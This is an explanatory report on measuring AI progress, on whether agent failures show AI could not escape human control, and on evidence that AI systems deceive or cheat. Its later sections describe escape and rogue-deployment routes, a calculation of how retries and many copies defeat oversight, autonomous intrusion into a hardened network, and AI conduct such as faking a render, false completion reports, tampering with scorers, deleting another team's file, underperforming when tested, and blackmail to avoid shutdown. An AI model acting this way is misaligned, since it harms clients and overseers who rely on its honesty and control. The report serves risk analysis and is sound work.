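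The human times behind METR's time horizons can also be wrong. METR averages only the successful human attempts at a task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that accounting for failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons could be too high, because the people METR timed were new to each task.

A model that recognises a test could also underperform on purpose, and its score would then be too low however careful the tester was.

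### Tests that have become too easy

When a model gets almost everything on a test right, the test can't measure how much better the next model is. Epoch AI explains that a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. Models improve so quickly that they spend little time in the middle of the range, where a test can distinguish between them.

By February 2026, METR's set of software tasks had too few long ones to measure the strongest models precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counts 19 tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. METR put the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

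In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly using information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR's own tests were only a supplement. When models score near the top of existing tests, outside testers can therefore become more dependent on the company whose model they are assessing.

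Results also take time to appear. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and in May 2026 it had no estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. On 9 November, it published observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 that dated from 23 September, 47 days earlier. If the leading time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 30% in that time. Annual reports fall much further behind, as Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* argues.

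### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published an update based on harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research depends on are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended ones. METR still rated tasks by how long people need for them. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. In the earlier data, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months.

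Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations they designed useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The two findings about evaluation design are compatible if a design can clear METR's bar without being good enough for its researchers to use.

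The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler tried several ways of allowing for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 12 hours could mean anything from about 5 to 28 hours. The trend could still be affected if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, because those tasks would then seem shorter than they should.

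Longer tasks are expensive to create. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 40 hours would require 4,000 hours of skilled work. Open-ended tasks also need human graders. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Cotra questions whether a time horizon means much beyond a few weeks. Most long software projects can be divided into shorter pieces, so a team of agents that can each do 80-hour tasks might complete projects that take a person years. An 80-hour horizon would then greatly understate what the team could do. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing it up well may take months.

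### Mathematics beyond the benchmark

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. AI mastered such problems within 14 months, so the low first score did not show that this was many years away.

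Scores on the test can rise by only another 2.4 points, so further progress has to be measured in other ways. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about how fast a computer can multiply two large tables of numbers, called matrices. For tables with n rows and n columns, the number of steps grows as n raised to some power. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof, which establishes that the lowest possible power is exactly 9/4. Decades of human work had lowered the known power to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible power to be 2.

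A day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Aaronson explains that VP ≠ VNP means no method can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a matrix, with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix.

These proofs are better evidence of capability than a high benchmark score. The models can't have memorised solutions that nobody had found, and Lean leaves little room for grading errors. The proofs show that AI can solve some famous open problems, but not how often it succeeds, because the companies choose which results to announce and a list of successes leaves out the failed attempts.

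### Why gains are largest where answers can be checked

Developers train recent models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training makes successful approaches more likely. This works best when software can check the answers, as a proof checker or a set of code tests can. The model can then practise on huge numbers of problems without a person grading them.

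The trends fit this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch AI's capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. All three draw heavily on programming and mathematics. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models on these measures.

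The fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

For writing, design and judgement, this predicts slower and less even progress. The parts that software can check, such as whether a reference exists or a 3D file has the right dimensions, should improve first. Judging whether a story is moving or a ring looks professional still requires a person, or an automated judge good enough to replace one.

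Training a model with a poor judge could partly teach it to produce work that only looks finished. The Center for AI Safety's judge, for example, accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as people did, so people had rejected at least 65% of the projects it approved.

But models can improve at skills that are hard to check. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which is mostly visual and audio work, rose quickly in 2026, though partly because of the better setup. Fine-tuning on novelists' complete works changed which writing trained writers preferred, and it didn't require a program that could recognise good prose. Developers can use human examples and opinions, which cost more than automatic checks but aren't limited to work with a single right answer.

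### How good have the forecasts been?

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest measured 50% time horizon on software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 led at the time with about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher figure because progress seemed to have sped up recently. Cotra put the chance of a time horizon above 40 hours at only one in five.

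About five weeks later, METR published its estimate of roughly 12 hours for Opus 4.6. On 5 March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's tasks from that period couldn't have tested either forecast properly, because both are above 16 hours, the point at which measurements using those tasks become unreliable.

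Other forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that AI systems would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified that summer. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Aaron Staley pointed out that the best score was 75% with less than a month left in the summer. The best score had been about 64% when the scenario came out, so models had made about half of the expected gain.

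The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also seen good arguments that AI would progress very fast in 2025, for example by reaching a time horizon of eight hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps.

| Forecast or scenario | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
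| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025 | 75% in August |
| Fast progress that Greenblatt had thought plausible | 8-hour horizon by August 2025 | 2 h 17 min (GPT-5) |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February |
| Greenblatt's expected speed-up of AI progress for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 2 times at Anthropic, by METR's estimate |

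The same forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Greenblatt's scenario for 2025 had AI improving too fast, and his forecast for 2026 apparently had it improving too slowly. *AI 2027* was too optimistic about SWE-bench, but Mowshowitz notes that, by METR's estimate for Anthropic, the acceleration of AI research is several months ahead of what *AI 2027* projected.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that that estimate also rules out some economists' view that a shortage of computing power would prevent extra research labour from speeding up progress much. But a shortage could still slow progress later, and METR is unsure of the figure. Davidson also admits underestimating how good AI already was at AI research.

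Enthusiasts have a worse record when they extend benchmark trends to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extending METR's trend with Epoch AI's index gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models of September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

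Part of the gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matches the models, the projections are still 33 and 41 times the internal figures. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

The internal figures could also be too low. If more than a fifth of the tasks that employees assign are impossible, no model can reach an 80% success rate, however short the tasks are. Naam responds to this objection and to the suggestion that Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable data, may be far ahead. The comparison is therefore good evidence against treating projected horizons as a forecast of office work, but weaker evidence about how much the best models can do.

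### Does any scale of capability have equal steps?

People on both sides also call new models huge leaps or small steps. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can support such claims. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C, but there is no similar reason to think that going from 40% to 50% on a benchmark is the same increase in ability as going from 80% to 90%.

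Lewis illustrates the problem with two versions of Claude. METR put the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than all earlier AI progress combined, but it is only about 1.3 doublings, compared with about eight to get from one minute to Opus 4.5. Lewis estimates that each doubling corresponds to about six percentage points on METR's tasks, so the same advance would raise a test score by about eight points.

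All of these descriptions fit the measurements, but they give very different impressions of the advance. Lewis suspects that measuring it in minutes exaggerates it, because the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A child learning multiplication might need weeks for a problem that a mathematics student solves in an hour, but few people would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics.

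Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that some doublings of AI's time horizon are harder to achieve than others. In a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

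Epoch AI's index has a related weakness. It is based on the assumption that scores rise with ability along the same S-shaped curve on every benchmark, with only the curve's position and steepness varying. On a typical benchmark, a rise from 27% to 50% therefore counts as one unit of ability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. A different curve could fit the scores equally well but convert the same rises into different amounts of ability.

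Lewis also doubts the acceleration that Epoch AI reported. METR's set combines very short software tasks with much longer ones, and scores began to rise faster about when models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. Epoch AI's index gained many new reasoning tests around the same time. If the newer tests respond more strongly to small gains in ability, steady progress would look like acceleration on both measures. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. WeirdML's steady trend fits this account, but it also fits Epoch AI's view that training focused on other skills.

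Lewis's argument still allows models to be ranked, since a model that scores higher across many tests is probably better. It also allows claims about results that matter in themselves, and Lewis suggests that money may be the least bad measure of these. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 completed 38 of 240 projects and Opus 4.8 completed 20. A client can work out what 18 more usable projects are worth without knowing how much more capable Fable 5 is, though the value depends on which projects they are.

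## Does failure at ordinary work show that AI could not escape human control?

An AI system escapes human control if it keeps acting when the people responsible for it want to stop or correct it but can't. It might copy itself to computers outside the company that built it. It might also run without permission on the company's own computers, which researchers call a rogue deployment. An agent's failures at ordinary work are some evidence against both possibilities, but weaker evidence than they appear, because work tests leave out several abilities that an escape could require and penalise mistakes that might not stop an escape.

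### The argument from incompetence

To a sceptic, escape looks like the hardest task an agent could attempt. It would have to get out of an environment built to contain it, obtain money and computing power, keep its own software running and respond to attempts to shut it down, perhaps for months. Much of the work would be unfamiliar, and nobody would answer its questions or correct its mistakes.

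Agents have trouble with long, unsupervised work even when everyone around them is helpful. Claude Fable 5.2, the best agent in ORGWorld, completed 69.6% of simulated workdays. If each day's result were independent of the others, its chance of completing thirty days in a row would be about 1 in 50,000 (0.696³⁰). Agents also report unfinished work as done, so an escaping agent might carry on as if a failed step had succeeded.

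In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to give AI power over important decisions only after it has worked reliably on less important ones, so a system with poor judgement would fail well before it could do much damage. They also want companies to restrict and monitor what AI systems can access, so their case for control doesn't depend on AI staying incompetent.

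The argument depends on people withholding access from unreliable systems, and they often don't. Anthropic, for example, gives models a growing share of its development work. This can be sensible when people review the results, but it means that a model can work close to important systems without being reliable. A model that can break into computers may not need to be given access.

The thirty-day figure also overstates how hard it would be for an AI to stay outside human control. An ORGWorld day counts as failed if the agent misses a single duty, but forgetting to answer a message would not return an escaped system to human control. The figure understates the difficulty in another way, because nobody in ORGWorld is trying to stop the agent.

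Some sceptics of AI don't find its weaknesses reassuring. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of the industry's claims, notes in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that ChatGPT can't reliably run a timer, but argues that AI can cause harm without matching people's general intelligence.

### Which abilities matter for an escape?

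AI companies and government testers assess fairly similar abilities. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview considers a model that already has powerful access inside an organisation and uses it to tamper with systems or decisions there, for example by altering the results of safety research. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's approach, adds AI that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top research teams, and so might produce more capable successors faster than people could check them. OpenAI rates how well its models can carry out cyberattacks, and British government testers have examined whether models could obtain money and computing power.

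| Ability | Do tests of ordinary work measure it? |
|---|---|
| Breaking into computer systems | No |
| Tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions | Slightly, when a test records forbidden actions |
| Acquiring money and computing power | Partly, through paid projects and AI-run shops |
| Working for a long time without supervision | Yes, but usually with cooperative colleagues |
| Doing AI research | Partly, through programming and research tasks |

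Failures at ordinary work are therefore evidence mainly about sustained, unsupervised work, and even there, results vary by type of task. The Decoder reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR used mostly software tasks, which are more like running a program on someone else's computer than scheduling television advertisements.

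An escape might not require every ability in the table. A rogue deployment would use the company's own computers, so it wouldn't need to earn money to rent any. METR studied this possibility with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. *Landmark new METR report*, from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that makes a podcast about AI risks, summarises METR's conclusion that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments". Whether models are inclined to do so is a separate question. Starting a small deployment is also much easier than keeping it going once people begin to look for it.

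### The effect of retries

Suppose an escape takes 20 steps, and a system has a 90% chance of completing each one. If one failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing all 20 is about 12%:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.122

The sceptic's argument depends heavily on the success rate per step. At 95% per step the chance of finishing would be about 36%, and at 99% about 82%. A small improvement per step, from 90% to 95%, would make an agent about three times as likely to finish.

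The calculation also assumes that the system gets one try. If it could start again up to 20 times at no cost, it would have 21 tries, and its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 93%:

1 − (1 − 0.122)²¹ ≈ 0.93

Free retries are unrealistic if people are watching. Suppose they notice half of the failed attempts and shut the system down for good each time they do. The system then succeeds on its first try, or it fails, goes unnoticed and is back where it started. If P is its overall chance of success:

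P = 0.122 + 0.878 × 0.5 × P, so P ≈ 0.22

Other assumptions give very different answers for the same 20 steps at 90% each:

| What happens after a failure | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The attempt ends | 12% |
| The system starts again, up to 20 times, and nobody notices | 93% |
| It starts again, but people stop it after 10% of failures | 58% |
| It starts again, but people stop it after 50% of failures | 22% |
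| It starts again, but people stop it after 90% of failures | 13% |
| It starts again, but always fails for the same reason | 12% |
| It can repeat each failed step once | 82% |

The 93% figure assumes that each try is independent of the last. On everyday tasks in ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra failed again about 77% of the time after failing a task once, well above its average failure rate. If a weakness that causes repeated failures blocks one step of an escape, 20 more tries may add almost nothing to the chance of success, so persistence can't be assumed to make up for unreliability. A different route or a newer model might avoid the weakness, though.

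The bottom row of the table supports the other side of the argument. Few projects require starting over after every mistake. A programmer whose code fails to run fixes the error and continues, and agents do the same. If a system that succeeds at each step 90% of the time can retry each failed step once, it completes 99% of steps and finishes all 20 about 82% of the time. A test that allows only one submission can't measure how well an agent would recover from mistakes it could see.

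The 22% is calculated as if catching the system once prevented any further attempts. But a company may run thousands of copies of a model, and stopping one doesn't stop the others unless someone understands what happened and acts on all of them. Stewart reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents based on leading models at the same time. With that many agents, a low success rate per attempt isn't enough to rule out an escape. If each of 30 million agents had a one-in-a-million chance of escaping, we would expect about 30 escapes. This calculation is too simple, because copies share the same weaknesses, most would presumably never try, and one failed attempt could alert everyone.

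So how often an agent fails can matter less than how often people notice a failure and what they do next, and tests of office work don't measure those last two things.

### A hardened network

On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The paper reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, without human help in every run they completed. This result conflicts with the view that AI agents are generally incompetent.

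The range, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it left none in Zero Energy. The times and costs below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

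| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No success | No success |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which suggests, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. If the attack took 20 steps, the model would need to complete each step almost 99% of the time to reach that rate, counting mistakes it recovered from as successes. But it succeeded on all three attempts at only half of CoworkerBench's office tasks. Someone who saw only those office results would have badly underestimated its ability to carry out the attack.

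The difference probably comes from the feedback each task provides. A model trying to get into a computer can see whether an attempt worked and try something else if it didn't, but an agent that offers an advertiser an unapproved slot gets no error message. AISI also reports that both Astra models did original security research during the test, forming ideas, running experiments and building their own tools. It hadn't seen this in its ranges before.

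The test conditions limit what this shows about an escape. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the range had automated security controls, but nobody was monitoring it or responding. The models could therefore fail repeatedly without consequences, as in the row of the retry table where nobody notices. The result is strong evidence that they can complete a long attack under those conditions, but it doesn't show how they would do against people who catch half of the failures.

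A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details but started roughly where an attacker with a foothold in the network would. A rogue model inside an AI company might start from a similar position, so the error matters less for that scenario than for an attack from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

AISI also tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the result doesn't mean that any customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a company. Those safeguards might also hinder a model acting on its own, but only if OpenAI applied them to its internal use too.

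Some other conditions could have made the test easier or harder. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access. AISI describes the result as a minimum and thinks the models can probably do more than this range required. It also considers the result consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework.

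Other tests show that GPT-6 Astra still has limits as an attacker. The security company Irregular set it challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "elite" category. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%, and also failed every elite challenge. An escaping model could therefore face harder targets than the network that GPT-6 Astra broke into 11 times out of 11.

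Containment can also fail when an AI agent uses unsophisticated methods. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reached real systems outside their security tests during the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. The tests involved attack tasks, so these weren't attempts to escape human control.

### Were the warnings about Mythos exaggerated?

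Sceptics could point to an earlier case, in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and many people suspected hype. Even the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had made a video warning about the model, says in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he saw a 50% chance that people had overstated its cyber capabilities.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. However, as Quinn reported at the time, AISI couldn't establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Zero Energy has since partly answered this question, though with models from another company and no human defenders.

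Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished between finding weaknesses in software (vulnerabilities) and turning a known weakness into a working attack (an exploit). An attacker needs both skills, and Anthropic had claimed a leap in both.

The evidence for exploits was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Some critics who argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good relied partly on comparisons with an early version of Mythos Preview and partly on benchmarks where both models already scored close to the maximum.

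The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was mixed. In April, 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, and in May they disclosed 262% more. But Anthropic had offered organisations up to $100 million in credits to check their software with Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier AI tools.

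Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Its practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Disclosures kept rising afterwards. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 serious flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, though this figure also reflects the extra spending.

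Anthropic's claim was therefore well supported for one skill and uncertain for the other. Exploiting flaws may matter more for an escape than finding them, because a model doesn't need to find a new flaw if it can use one that nobody has fixed.

### Why haven't attacks increased more?

If AI were so good at hacking, we might expect more victims. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 launched, and again in September. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports no detectable increase in the share who had experienced one. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November British officials were warning that an unprecedented rise in attacks was coming, but had not yet seen attacks increase to match the surge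 in newly found flaws.

This is evidence against predictions of an immediate catastrophe. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do, because Fable 5 has safeguards, companies have been fixing flaws at record speed, and a poll of adults would miss most attacks on organisations.

On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used cheap open models and illegally resold access, and the NCSC noted that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 177 reported attacks with known or suspected AI use in 2026 up to 17 November, compared with 80 in 2025. AI reportedly did some of the attack work itself in 79 of the 177, compared with 13 of the 80. The database counts published reports, so some of the increase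 may come from greater attention.

In nearly all of these cases, a person chose the target and wanted the attack to happen. The cases show what AI can do for an attacker, but not whether an AI system could keep itself running without anyone's help. A period with few recorded crimes wouldn't rule that out either.

### METR's view of Claude Mythos 5.2

Of the abilities on the list, AI research could most quickly make the rest of the list out of date. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 is especially useful here because it tested the same underlying model that led ORGWorld. Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

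METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a program can check. It thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. In June, METR had concluded more narrowly that Mythos 5 was unlikely to be able to reliably automate leading research projects that take several weeks.

The judgement on Mythos 5.2 rests on fairly little direct testing. METR relied mainly on one demanding task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on a questionnaire and interview that Anthropic provided. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR's observations date from September, before it finished its longer investigation at Anthropic.

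A model could also help produce more capable successors long before it could replace every researcher. METR estimates that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before. If that estimate is right, the weaknesses sceptics rely on may disappear sooner than past progress would suggest.

METR takes a similar position in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Mowshowitz goes further and objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed its threshold for automated research, but still tentatively accepts Anthropic's low rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour.

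### Official assessments of the risk

The *International AI Safety Report*, which experts wrote for a group of governments, judged in early 2026 that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities for a loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. The assessment predates every model in the Zero Energy test. The experts could still be right about sustained independence, which that test didn't measure, but they had no evidence of AI breaking into a hardened network.

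AI companies have become somewhat less confident since then. In September, with the release of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had an interest in a reassuring assessment of its own product, which makes the increase more credible. But "low" doesn't correspond to a published probability, so nobody can tell how large the change was.

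The British government responded to the Zero Energy result on the day AISI published it. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells all organisations that progress in leading AI models changes the risks they face. It covers attacks on their networks and doesn't estimate the chance that an AI system will escape control.

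## How good is the evidence that AI systems mislead users or resist control?

News reports about deceptive AI often mix three behaviours. An agent may report work as done when it isn't, cheat by taking a forbidden shortcut, or act against the people in charge of it, for instance to avoid a shutdown. There is a lot of evidence for false reports and cheating, much of it from ordinary work. There is less evidence that AI systems resist control, and most of it comes from scenarios that researchers wrote to test for it.

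Any of these behaviours could be an error, a trained habit or part of a plan. A model makes an error when, for example, it loses track of which tests it has run. It learns a habit when training rewards work that passes a check, because work that only appears to pass earns the same reward. It follows a plan when it takes steps towards a goal and hides them from people who would object. Giving the model correct information should stop an error but may not stop a habit. A model with a plan should behave differently when it can detect people watching.

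### A picture in place of a render

One client in the Remote Labor Index wanted to redesign a bathroom. From a scanned plan, photos and measurements, the agent had to produce a floor plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and photorealistic renders, which are images computed from a 3D model. The Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5.5's 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. The render looked good only because GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator instead of the 3D model.

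This could cost a client money, because a real render uses the measurements in the 3D model, while a generated picture can show a bath that doesn't fit.

Error doesn't explain this well, because generating a picture is a different operation from rendering a model. GPT-5.5 may have misunderstood the brief as asking for any attractive picture of the bathroom. But it also delivered the malformed 3D model, so anyone who opened that file could see that it didn't match the picture. An agent carefully planning to deceive the client would probably have hidden the mismatch better.

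A trained habit is more plausible, because training with a judge that sees only the picture would reward the fake. The second agent, which criticised each draft, may have added to the pressure. But this is one case, and we can't tell from the files why GPT-5.5 did it.

AI systems often make false reports, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in its handover notes in SWE-CoWork. Many of these could be honest errors, since a human programmer who hasn't run the right test may also believe the code works.

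### How often do agents cheat?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

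| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan repeated each version of a scenario five times. If each scenario had one version, 0.8% would be a single run in 125, so chance could explain the order of the top few models, but not the gap between the top and the bottom. Gray Swan wrote scenarios in which cheating was possible, so the 62.8% doesn't mean that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats on most office work.

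The large differences between models, including three from Google, suggest that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model. In July 2026, after studying five leading models in cybersecurity tests, AISI similarly concluded that cheating depends substantially on training techniques, not only on how capable a model is, according to The Decoder. AISI hadn't prompted any of the models to cheat, and it considers its rates lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, when asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

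Some cheating happens because nobody has stated the rules. Kouremetis (2026) tested this in *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, by running 22 models on 23 hacking challenges with three versions of the instructions. With the ordinary instructions, models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for example by looking up published solutions. When the instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%.

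Misunderstood rules could therefore explain up to about three-quarters of the original cheating, though the threat of failure may also have deterred models that already knew the rules. Misunderstanding poorly explains the remaining 8.5%. Eight models still passed challenges by cheating under the strictest instructions, and some cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Stricter instructions increased cheating in four models.

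### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known evidence that AI might resist control is *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

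Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was contrived. It had left the model no harmless way to achieve its goal, and had placed the important facts so close together that a model might treat the affair as a clue it was supposed to use. Anthropic also knew of no such case in real use. The experiment shows that models with ordinary safety training could choose blackmail when nobody had suggested it, but its rates can't be used to estimate how often an office assistant would do so.

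These results are also old. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never behaved this way in the same kind of scenario, but that it often recognised such scenarios as tests.

### The comparison with ape language research

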